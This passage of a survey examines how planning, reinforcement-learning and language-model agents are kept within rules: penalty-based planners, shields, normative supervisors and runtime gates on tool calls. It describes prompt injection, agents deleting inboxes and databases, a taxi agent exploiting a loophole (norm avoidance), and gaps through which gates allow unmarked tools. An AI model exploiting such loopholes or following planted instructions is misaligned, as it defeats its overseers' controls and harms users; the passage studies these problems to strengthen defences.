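The sum counts each distinct combination of P, R and I once. If the line listed only P, five penalties of 3 points would be counted once, and the total would be 3 instead of 15.

The program applies penalties at each step, so a captain who is ordered to take command and needs three steps to reach headquarters is penalized three times on the way. Breaking a rule that has no penalty statement adds no penalty points. Tummala had asked whether such rules should have a default penalty, and whether to disable an agent once its total passes a maximum. AOPL-P includes neither, so if a policy writer forgets a penalty statement, a penalty-minimizing agent can ignore that rule.

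Penalties also help an agent choose when every option breaks a rule. A captain who authorized a mission and is then ordered to command it breaks one rule by taking command and another by disobeying the order. If the penalty is 3 points for taking command and 2 for disobeying, an agent that minimizes penalties will disobey.

### Two routes across town

In one of Tummala and Inclezan's examples, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and a school bus is stopped between locations 14 and 13 at step 3. The policy obliges the car not to move while a school bus is stopped.

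Each drive between neighbouring locations takes 15 time units at speeds up to 35 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph, and 5 units above that. Stopping takes 2 units. The controller puts the agent in either *emergency* or *non-emergency* mode, and two *weak constraints*, which add a cost to an answer set instead of eliminating it, rank the plans:

    :~ add_time(T,I), time_priority(Y). [T@Y,I]
    :~ add_penalty(R,P,I), penalty_priority(Y). [P@Y,R,I]

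In emergency mode, time has priority 2 and penalties have priority 1, so the solver minimizes time and uses penalties only to break ties. Non-emergency mode reverses the two numbers. The emergency plan is as follows:

| Step | Action | Speed limit | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 10 | 3 for speeding, 3 for the sign |
| 1 | drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 mph | 5 | 3 for speeding |
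| 2 | drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 10 | 3 for speeding |
| 3 | drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 mph | 5 | 3 for speeding |
| Total | | | 30 | 15 |

The non-emergency plan goes the long way round and breaks no rule:

| Step | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive from 6 to 11 at 15 mph | 15 |
| 1 | drive from 11 to 12 at 65 mph | 5 |
| 2 | drive from 12 to 14 at 15 mph | 15 |
| 3 | stop at 14 for the school bus | 2 |
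| 4 | drive from 14 to 13 at 25 mph | 15 |
| 5 | drive from 13 to 10 at 15 mph | 15 |
| Total | | 67 |

The emergency plan's first action breaks two rules. The earlier framework, which has Safe, Normal and Risky modes, would count this as one non-compliant action, whereas AOPL-P penalizes both violations.

Some of the speeds in the emergency plan are arbitrary. On the roads where the car drives at 85 mph, driving at 65 mph would take the same 5 units and incur the same 3 points, so the solver could return either speed. The car could apparently also take the two 15 mph roads at 65 mph and finish in 20 units with the same 15 points. Either the published plan is not the best one, or the model of the town does not allow 65 mph on those two roads.

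### The rooms and traffic experiments

Tummala and Inclezan compared AOPL-P with the earlier framework in two domains, running each scenario ten times on the same computer and averaging the run times. Emergency mode replaced Risky, and non-emergency mode replaced Normal.

| Domain | Scenarios | AOPL-P | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 | under 0.5 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Traffic, six speeds | 10 | about 4 to 5 seconds | under 2 seconds |
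| Traffic, eleven speeds | 3 | 13 to 19 seconds | under 2 seconds |

In the rooms domain, an agent must cross a nine-room building. It can unlock doors with keys or a badge, and some doors open from only one side. The policy obliges the agent to use a key before the badge, limits the badge to three uses, and normally keeps the agent out of rooms that are on fire or contaminated. In all 14 scenarios, each AOPL-P mode found a plan of the same length as its counterpart in the earlier framework. AOPL-P was faster, and the researchers believe this is because it only adds up points and times, while the earlier framework also computes percentages of compliant actions.

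The traffic domain is harder because the solver has to choose a speed for every stretch of road as well as a route. On a route with six stretches, six speeds give 46,656 combinations and eleven give about 1.8 million. The solver does not try them all, but AOPL-P still needed 3 to 16 rounds of optimization, compared with 2 to 6 for the earlier framework, which stops sooner because it treats plans of equal length as equally fast. With eight speeds instead of six, most of the first ten scenarios took roughly twice as long or more.

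They later sped up AOPL-P by making it skip policy rules about actions the agent cannot physically perform at a given step, such as stopping at a place where it isn't. This reduced the times to about 3 seconds with six speeds and 4.5 to 6 seconds with eleven. The policies had at most 11 rules, so the tests give little idea of how AOPL-P would perform with a full traffic code.

The extra computation produces more sensible driving. In non-emergency mode, the car keeps close to the speed limit because time breaks ties between plans with equal penalties, whereas in Normal mode it sometimes drives far below the limit. Non-emergency mode also finds the plan with the lowest penalty when no compliant plan exists, a case in which Normal mode finds no plan.

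### Any saving of time outweighs any ordinary penalty

Both modes rank plans in *lexicographic* order, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In emergency mode, the agent compares penalties only when two plans take equally long. It therefore prefers a plan with 30 time units and 15 penalty points to one with 31 units and no points, and would still prefer it if the penalty were 1,500 points. In non-emergency mode, the agent accepts any delay to avoid a single point.

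Many people would want something in between. For example, the car could take the short route past the "Do not enter" sign but keep to the speed limits. That would take 15 + 10 + 15 + 15 = 55 units and incur 3 penalty points.

| Plan | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, speeding | 30 | 15 |
| Short route, within the limits | 55 | 3 |
| Long route | 67 | 0 |

Neither mode will choose the middle plan, but a *weighted sum* could. If one penalty point counts as much as *w* time units, the plans score 30 + 15*w*, 55 + 3*w* and 67. The middle plan has the lowest score when *w* is between about 2.1 and 4.

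Choosing *w* is difficult. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that the right weights vary greatly between driving scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. They too use a lexicographic order for self-driving cars, but put collision avoidance at the top.

In general, no single numerical score can reproduce a lexicographic order. Halder and colleagues therefore round each measure to a limited set of values, so that they can combine all the measures into one number with the most important in the leading digits. For example, if penalties in emergency mode always totalled less than 1,000, the score could be 1,000 times the rounded time plus the penalty. Rounding also makes the priorities less extreme, because when two plans' times round to the same value, the next measure decides between them.

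AOPL-P's own solution is to let the controller set a maximum time. The agent then looks for the lowest-penalty plan that finishes within that time. With a limit of 60 units, the agent would choose the middle plan. This mode seems the best for most urgent tasks, since a controller is more likely to know when the car has to arrive than how many seconds a traffic offence is worth.

Someone also has to set the points by hand. Tummala and Inclezan chose the scale from 1 to 3 for illustration and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set real penalties. In emergency mode the numbers hardly matter, because they only break ties. They matter much more under a deadline, when the agent may have to choose between several small violations and one large one. Three 1-point speeding offences carry the same total penalty as ignoring a "Do not enter" sign, and not everyone would agree that they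 are equally bad.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, avoid this kind of addition by ranking the rules. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the right side of a double line, the car will cross the line to avoid a collision, and no number of line crossings outweighs one collision. They also measure violations more finely than AOPL-P, whose speeding penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit. One version of their speed rule multiplies the time the car spends above the limit by its largest excess over the limit, so 85 mph is worse than 65.

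### Harm to people

A large penalty for endangering people would not protect them in emergency mode, where the agent puts time first. In scenario 5 of the traffic experiments, the car has to drive from location 6 to location 4 through location 5, where pedestrians are crossing at step 1. Stopping for them takes 2 time units. The agent would drive on to save those 2 units, however large the penalty.

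Tummala and Inclezan therefore give violations of the rules about pedestrians and school buses a special value, such as 50 points, and add a constraint:

    :- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).

The constraint eliminates every plan that incurs such a penalty. The number 50 is then only a label, since any other value would have the same effect. If every plan endangers someone, the constraint leaves the agent with no plan. Controllers can prepare for such cases by replacing the constraint with a weak constraint that minimizes these penalties before anything else.

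With the constraint in place, the emergency agent drives to location 5 at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians, and drives on at 45 mph. This takes 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 time units and incurs a 6-point penalty for speeding. The Risky agent drove at 65 mph, didn't stop, and continued at 15 mph, which took one fewer step but 20 time units. The new plan is therefore faster and better for the pedestrians.

But the speed limit on the road to the crossing is 25 mph. In the model, a car can go from 85 mph to a standstill in one step, so its approach speed puts nobody at risk. On a real road, speeding towards a crossing endangers people. The World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries* reports that a 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. A pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h (40 mph) as at 50 km/h (31 mph). AOPL-P still treats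 speeding towards a crossing as an ordinary violation because it breaks a rule about speed, not one about pedestrians.

An author can close this gap with a strict rule against speeding on any road that leads to a crossing, and give it the special penalty. Raising the existing speeding penalty only when pedestrians are present would not work, because a penalty statement's conditions can depend only on fixed facts. More broadly, the constraint protects people only from dangers that someone has thought to label. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm directly, as the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. This measure covers every kind of collision, but the planner then has to predict them.

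### The case for modelling violations

Tummala and Inclezan have two uses in mind for agents that can break rules: rescues and simulations of people. Penalties help with rescues because the agent can look for the least serious violation that achieves the goal. They help with simulations because people who break rules often try to keep the consequences small.

For example, a traffic authority could test whether its fines deter drivers. Suppose the three plans from location 6 to location 10 are the only ones, and drivers weigh time against points. They will pass the "Do not enter" sign rather than take the long route if a point is worth less than 4 time units to them. Doubling the penalty for the sign to 6 points lowers that threshold to 2. But neither built-in mode can simulate these drivers, because neither trades time against points. AOPL-P also penalizes every violation, while real drivers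 know they will probably not get caught.

A programmer could write penalties into an ASP planner as weak constraints, without a policy language. Tummala and Inclezan prefer AOPL-P because it handles exceptions and priorities between rules, and because engineers can check the policy for contradictions and gaps before the agent uses it. AOPL-P also records which rule the agent broke at which step, and a program can use this record to explain the agent's behavior.

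### Answering "why" with an alternative

Merhout and Inclezan published a program in July 2026 that uses penalties to answer questions about an agent's choices. The program is based on an idea from social science that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. It therefore works out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

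The main example is an agent that schedules nurses in a hospital. Its policy has twenty rules: one against understaffing a shift, one for giving nurses consecutive days off, and eighteen about individual nurses' preferences. The penalty for understaffing is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three is penalized 7 points. Every other violation is penalized 3 points.

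The user fills in a template to ask why the agent did or did not assign a nurse to a shift on a certain date. The program then takes these steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint that rules out what the agent did.
2. Run the scheduler again with this constraint.
3. Find the penalties in the new schedule.
4. Look up the English sentence for each broken rule and present these sentences as the agent's reasons.

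For example, a user asks why nurse Zelda had a day off on February 3, 2024. The program adds the constraint

    :- assigned(zelda, 34, weekly_day_off).

where 34 is the day of the year. The new schedule incurs a 3-point penalty for violating Zelda's preference that her first day off each week be a Saturday. February 3 was a Saturday, so the program has found the reason.

### When the search runs out of time

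Another user asks why Howard did not have the day shift on February 8. Howard has no recorded preferences, so the solver must check whether it can fit him in without upsetting any other nurse. This search would go on indefinitely, so the program stops it after 5 seconds and uses the latest schedule found, in which a nurse named Yanni works a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. According to the explanation, if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", with Yanni's preference given as an example.

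The program has not established this. It has found one schedule that violates a rule, but its search did not finish, so a schedule without violations may exist. A note below the explanation mentions that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. If one does violate none, no rule kept Howard off the day shift, and the agent picked one good schedule out of many.

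The program could check this by having the solver search for any schedule that gives Howard the day shift and incurs no penalty. If the solver proves that there is none, the explanation is correct. If it finds one, the program should report that the choice was arbitrary. If time runs out again, the program should report that the check was inconclusive.

An earlier system can answer questions about arbitrary choices. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that shops for glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. Asked why it did not leave with both, it explains that it would have had to steal one, which is worse than leaving one behind.

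Kasenberg and colleagues' system also compares the violations in the alternative with those in the robot's actual plan. This matters when the actual plan breaks rules too. If a hospital has too few nurses to staff every shift, every schedule incurs a penalty for understaffing, so listing that penalty would not explain why the agent chose one schedule over another.

Merhout and Inclezan's template covers one action at a time, and they leave questions about several actions to future work. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that users also need to ask "why A rather than B?", which usually requires a hypothetical plan that includes B and leaves out A. In ASP this would take only a second constraint. For example, to ask why Yanni rather than Howard had a day shift, the program would require that Howard have the shift and that Yanni not have it.

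Penalties alone also cannot explain the choices of an agent in emergency mode. Suppose a passenger asks why the car drove past the "Do not enter" sign. If it hadn't, it might have taken the long route, which has no penalties, so the program would find no broken rule to give as a reason. The car passed the sign because the long route takes 37 more time units. An explanation for this agent has to compare times first and penalties second, as the agent did.

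### Do the explanations help?

Merhout and Inclezan showed the explanations about Zelda and Howard to 12 people. Nine said that each explanation made sense on first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard, and one of them suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision. Nobody said that Howard's explanation made no sense, even though its main claim was unproven. Readers who find an explanation clear still cannot tell from the text whether the solver finished its search.

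Kasenberg and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 89 people read conversations with the shopping robot. One group read the system's normal answers, another read vague answers that mentioned only "more important rules", and a third read answers that contained barely translated logical formulas. People understood the normal answers best. The group that read them also trusted the robot more than the group that read the formulas, but the difference in trust between the normal and vague groups was not statistically significant.

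Neither study included people who received no explanation, but *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) did. Its 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Explanations that compared the agent's action with an alternative produced more trust than full explanations, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Lower confidence can be reasonable, for example when a user learns that a car passed a "Do not enter" sign to save time. A better test would include some wrong decisions and measure whether explanations help people notice them.

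## Permission rules for reinforcement-learning agents

AOPL planners take a policy as input and search for a plan that fits it. A reinforcement-learning agent has no step at which a policy could come in. In *Q-learning*, a common training method, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes *a* in *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. When an action brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the agent corrects its estimate:

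    Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A low estimate does not show whether an action is forbidden or just slow.

The simplest way to add a rule is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it breaks the rule. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Engineers also have to retrain the agent from scratch whenever the rules change, as Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. The alternative is to leave the learned strategy alone and add a separate program that can block actions before the agent takes them. Because the agent has a value for every action,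 it can take the next-best one if the program blocks its first choice.

### Shields

A *shield* stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute it from a set of rules and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rules are written in *linear temporal logic*, which describes sequences of states. For example, `G ¬over_edge` means "the car is never over the edge". In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step. In another, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

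The software works out the safe actions in advance by treating the problem as a game against the environment:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. Allow an action only if no response to it leads to a lost state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the car moves 3 squares per step and can change its speed by at most 1 at the start of each step. With 2 free squares ahead, it can no longer stop in time. Braking to 2 takes it to the last square, and braking to 1 then takes it over the edge. With 5 free squares ahead, keeping its speed would leave it with 2, so the shield allows only braking. An AOPL rule against driving over the edge would not apply until the last step, when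 braking no longer helps.

The shield guarantees that the agent follows the rules during and after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. It blocks only actions that are unsafe in the model. The model can be coarse, since a shield for the cliff needs the car's distance and speed but not the scenery. However, it must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the guarantee no longer holds. If every action carries some small risk, no action is safe in this strict sense, which is a reason to guarantee safety only with a certain probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers such guarantees.

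Shields suit rules about what must never happen, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. They can therefore handle "return the key within an hour" but not "return the key eventually". Neufeld and colleagues add that linear temporal logic cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations, so they use defeasible deontic logic instead.

### Checking the rules at every step

Their *normative supervisor* works out which actions comply while the agent is running, so an engineer can change the rules without recomputing or retraining anything. They tested it on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" policy forbids this. At each move, the supervisor does the following:

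1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the available moves.
2. It turns these into logical facts and adds the rules. "Eat a ghost" is not one of the moves, so further rules define which moves count as eating. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is one step away from the square to the north.
3. A theorem prover derives which moves the policy forbids.
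4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor scores each available move by supposing that it is obligatory, then subtracting the number of rules this defeats from the number that apply. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest score.

A move from step 4 breaks no rule if the facts and definitions are right. This guarantee covers only one move at a time, so Pac-Man can still walk into a trap. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the vegan policy has only two kinds of trap: a passage with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. The score in step 5 does not weight the rules by seriousness, so one grave violation can score better than two trivial ones.

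Neufeld (2022) says in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that the supervisor needs only a function that lists the facts true in each state, not a model of the environment. This slightly understates what the supervisor needs, because the definition of eating contains a small model of the game, including how far a ghost can move in one step.

Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. Adding the supervisor reduced the ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043, the win rate from 90.9% to 90.7%, and the average score from 1,608 to 1,210. Most of the lost points came from uneaten ghosts, which were worth 200 each. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and step 5 took about 46 milliseconds in the rare cases that needed it.

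A stricter policy also barred Pac-Man from eating the power pellets, so that the ghosts would never be scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of games, even though a player can win without power pellets. One reason is that the agent was trained without the rule. It still ranked the blocked move first, and its second-ranked move was sometimes to stand still, which left Pac-Man stuck until a ghost arrived.

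Training the agent with the rules avoids this mismatch. In Neufeld's version, the supervisor punishes forbidden moves during training instead of blocking them, and the agent learns separate estimates for punishments and for points. The size of the punishment made no difference to the result. Conflicts between rules are harder to build into training. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does not address them, while a method described on AIhub, "ordered normative restraining bolts", makes each rule a separate training objective. An earlier version of this method set the penalties by trial and error and could not guarantee that the best learned strategy would break as few rules as possible.

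### Emergency plans

Suppose a self-driving car follows every traffic rule it was trained on but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Its operator wants a new rule at once, and retraining will take time. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stopgap for such cases. Once the agent has violated a rule, an ASP solver takes over the choice of actions. It needs the current state, the rules and their penalties, the agent's own ranking of actions, and a description of how the world changes. It returns a plan of up to *k* steps:

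1. Generate the possible sequences of actions.
2. Reject a sequence if anything the rest of the world might do would turn it into a violation.
3. If this rejects every sequence, look for one with the lowest penalty.
4. Among equally good sequences, prefer the one closest to the agent's ranking.
5. Carry out the first action or two, then plan again.

Step 2 takes the most computation. An ordinary ASP constraint would accept a plan if at least one possible course of events turned out well, so Adam and Eiter use a special encoding that accepts a plan only if every possible course of events turns out well.

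If a plan passes step 2 and the description of the world is correct, the agent commits no violation for the next *k* steps. Because a strict planner can leave the agent stuck, the experiments use a looser variant that weighs penalties against rewards. They show how well this variant works in practice but do not test the guarantee.

In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 100 by 100 squares to reach a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. Plants stay put and frogs move at random. These are the results when the planner took account of squares up to 3 away from the agent:

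| Grid | Agent | Killed per run | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plants | learned strategy alone | 11.2 | under 1 ms |
| | planning 1 step ahead | 6.0 | 179 ms |
| | planning 6 steps ahead | 3.5 | 283 ms |
| 250 plants, 250 frogs | learned strategy alone | 6.8 | 47 ms |
| | planning 1 step ahead | 3.3 | 284 ms |
| | planning 6 steps ahead | 1.5 | 1,438 ms |

Adam and Eiter note that planning one step ahead amounts to using the normative supervisor, so the table also shows how much planning further ahead helps. With frogs on the grid, extending the view to 5 squares raised the time for six-step plans to 6.5 seconds and did not save any additional lives. A short view also limits what a plan can guarantee. With a radius of 3, the agent cannot see a frog 4 squares away, yet the two can meet after two steps. The published results for this game do not include how much longer the agent's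 routes became.

The Pac-Man results do include the effect on task performance. In a large maze with four ghosts, an agent using only the learned strategy ate 2.28 ghosts per game, won 81% of games and scored 2,581 points. With a view of 5 squares, planning one step ahead reduced this to 0.09 ghosts, but wins fell to 78% and the score to 2,023. Planning six steps ahead resulted in 0.03 ghosts eaten, 88% of games won and 2,212 points. Each plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for the game.

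The planner needs only a ranking of actions, so the agent does not have to be learned. Adam and Eiter also applied it to a network router that normally deletes the content it used least recently. The new rules prohibited the router from keeping news too long or deleting government content too soon. In the busiest of five simulations, violations fell from 2,451 to 128, and the number of requests the router could answer from its own storage fell from 10 to 7.

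### The Pinocchio pipeline

All of these methods start from a policy that somebody has already settled. Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, lets several parties dispute which rules apply in each situation. The agent is Pinocchio, and a program that represents the parties plays his adviser, Jiminy Cricket. During training, the program judges the result of every action:

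1. It extracts facts from the new state, such as "on the road".
2. Each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a set of rules that turn facts into arguments and specify which arguments attack which. The program collects the arguments that bear on each norm.
3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that those attack, and repeats this with what is left. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie.
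4. If the norm itself survives and the agent is not complying with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop there to pick up passengers. The police avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby. No argument attacks this reply, so the company's exception fails and a taxi that stops on the road violates the norm. A policy writer using AOPL could express the same exception and counter-exception with preferences, but would first have to collect everyone's rules and rank them. In Alcaraz's design, engineers can remove the avatars after training, so the deployed car does not have to contain the company's reasoning.

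The agent learns one set of Q-values for reward and another for violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In this example, a customer is waiting near a parking spot and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
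| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent learns a second set of values that estimate future violations, so it can learn to avoid an action that is allowed now but leads to an unavoidable violation later. Alcaraz faults normative supervisors for missing such cases, and for giving the agent no estimate of later violations when every action is illegal. However, the values are estimated from experience, so there is no proof that the agent will comply. A new norm also requires new training, although an operator can switch some existing norms on and off.

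Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. The taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points, compared with 79 for the best compliant route. The tests compared two versions of the agent but included no agent trained without norms, so they do not show how much reward the taxi gave up by complying.

In a variant without time pressure before the pickup, the taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger. The speed limit did not apply when a passenger was late, and the simulation counted any evening passenger as late, so the taxi could then drive fast without breaking a rule. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and devotes part of the thesis to reducing it. Writing the rules more carefully would help in this case, but he doubts that rule writers can foresee every such loophole, and the history of software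 bugs supports his doubt.

### When the facts are wrong

Like Arkin's ethical governor, every method here relies on an outside source for facts such as "the ghost is scared" or "a parking spot is near". On a real robot, a program has to derive these facts from camera images and other sensor readings. This step is called *labelling*, and a single error in it can make the rules fail. If the shield for the cliff receives "6 free squares" when there are 5, it lets the car keep its speed, and the car goes over the edge. Small error rates also add up. If a labeller makes an independent mistake at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%.

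The experiments with Pac-Man, the frogs and the taxi do not test labelling, because the game supplies the facts. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex settings the supervisor will be only as accurate as the agent's picture of its surroundings. Alcaraz suggests simple comparisons where the state contains numbers, such as speed and speed limit, and a classifier or language model for images and sound. But a classifier or language model can also label the state incorrectly. Labelling errors are a less severe problem for software agents, because a runtime gate can read their commands as text.

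Caution can partly compensate for doubtful labels. The supervisor already forbids a move if a scared ghost *might* enter the same square, and an engineer could likewise count a square as free only when confidence in the sensor readings is high. But caution can also hurt performance. When Neufeld and colleagues marked whole regions around the power pellets as dangerous, Pac-Man lost every game. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites other researchers' shields for partial and delayed observations, but a sensor that reports a wrong value with high confidence is a different problem.

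Correct labels can also go out of date within a single step. In an early test, Pac-Man and a blue ghost he was not allowed to eat moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost became scared on arrival and Pac-Man ate it. The supervisor had found nothing wrong with the move because the ghost was not scared before the move, when the supervisor checked.

Training an agent on a classifier's labels could increase the violations that the classifier misses. If the classifier mistakes shaded pavement for road, an agent that learns from violation signals will find that driving on shaded pavement brings no penalty, and may start to seek it out. An agent trained without the rules would encounter the same error only by chance.

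The best argument for keeping the rules in a separate program is that engineers can then test the labeller on its own, for example against images that people have labelled. Unlike a penalty incorporated into the Q-values, the supervisor also logs the facts behind each violation, so an engineer can check whether a fact or a rule was wrong.

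## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing *tool calls*, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments. To pay a bill, it might write `send_money(recipient="4471", amount=120)`. The software around the model, called the *harness*, then makes the payment. The tool's name, the account number and the amount are already symbols that a rule can test, so the call needs no labelling.

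A *runtime gate* is a program that checks each proposed call against a policy before the harness runs it. Much of the interest in gates comes from *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Agents also go wrong without an attacker, by drifting from the task or misreading a result. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. A gate works the same way with or without an attacker, because its decision does not depend on why the model proposed the call.

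### Allow, ask or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness whose gate has three possible results. It can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The result depends on the tool, its arguments, the current state of the harness and the policy. The gate works through these steps and stops at the first that gives a result:

1. Deny the call if a built-in safety check classes it as unsafe.
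2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny the call if it matches a prohibition set for the current run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. Ask the user if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Jin and colleagues call this procedure conservative, and the harness does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. But the last step effectively allows every tool that nobody has marked. If an engineer adds a payment tool, forgets to mark it and writes no rule for it, the agent may pay anyone unless it is in read-only mode. The order of the rules also matters, because the gate never reaches a narrow prohibition placed below a broad permission. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for Agentao.

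### States without a transition diagram

Most of this can be described in AOPL's terms. A tool call with its arguments is an elementary action. The state consists of the facts the gate has recorded, such as earlier calls, their results and the user's identity. Asking the user is one way to handle an underspecified action, though gates also prompt the user about risky actions that a rule covers explicitly.

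Gates handle obligations less well, because they can refuse a call but cannot make the agent propose one. A gate cannot enforce "report every suspicious invoice", for example. Engineers can sometimes turn an obligation into a precondition instead. In one case study in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a gate stopped a programming agent from publishing its code until security scans had covered every recent edit, though the gate still could not make the agent run the scans.

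Gates also usually lack a model of what actions do. A typical gate has rules about `send_money` but no law that a payment lowers the balance, so it cannot predict the effects of an action as a shield does. It may therefore allow a payment that leaves too little money for the rent.

Writing such a model is harder for these agents because their tools can change while they work. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) divides the description of the world into modules, each with its own fluents and causal laws, and treats "load this module" as an action. Suppose an agent has to compute 23 × 17 and has no calculator. Loading the calculator module adds a multiplication action and the laws that govern it. The old laws determine whether loading is possible and what it directly causes, but the resulting state must already satisfy the new module's laws relating fluents. Loading a tool can therefore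 change existing fluents as an indirect effect.

Ji translates these descriptions into ASP, so a designer can check whether a goal is still reachable after a tool or a policy changes. This check is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, as is ordinary planning. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The method is meant for analysing a harness and does not replace the software that runs the tools.

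### Rules on a single call

How much a gate can enforce depends on what its rules can refer to. A useful test is the policy "money goes only to a payee the user has confirmed".

The simplest rules refer only to the proposed call and some fixed facts. Progent and AgentSpec are rule languages for language-model agents that work mainly in this way. Amazon's Cedar, a general language for access control, has rules about a person's identity and groups and the attributes of a resource. In a neutral notation, the payee policy becomes

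    deny send_money(recipient = p) if p not in confirmed_payees

This rule works only if something else keeps the list of payees up to date. If the user confirms a new plumber in conversation, another program has to detect this and add the plumber's account. According to Tiffany and colleagues, Progent can have a language model rewrite its rules after a tool returns a result, but then the policy depends on a model whose input includes outside material.

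Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) say in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that typical rules of this kind inspect the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session, although some AgentSpec rules refer to history. A flag meaning "the user has confirmed" would not be enough, because it does not record which payee the user confirmed.

A gate that can prompt the user needs to check only the tool's name. It can show the account number before every payment and let the user confirm the payee. This enforces the policy exactly, but the user must answer a question for every payment, including repeat payments to the same landlord. Rules that refer to history are useful mainly because they let the gate reuse an earlier answer.

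### Rules on a sequence of calls

A policy in Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, is a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes permitted sequences of calls. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` lets the agent send an email only after reading the inbox. The gate allows a call if the calls so far, including that one, could begin a sequence that fits the pattern. A pattern can also store a call's arguments and result under a name, and short Python functions can compare later arguments with them.

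Suppose the agent has a tool, `confirm_payee`, that shows the user an account number and returns "yes" or "no". For a task with one payment, the policy could be

    (confirm_payee@answers)+ . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_confirmed))

    def is_confirmed(p):
        return any(a.args["payee"] == p and a.result == "yes"
                   for a in answers)

The `+` means "one or more times", and `@answers` stores each question and its answer in a list. The payment goes through only if the list contains a "yes" for that payee. If the user confirms a payee and later answers "no", this version still allows the payment because the earlier "yes" is still in the list. The function should use the latest answer about each payee.

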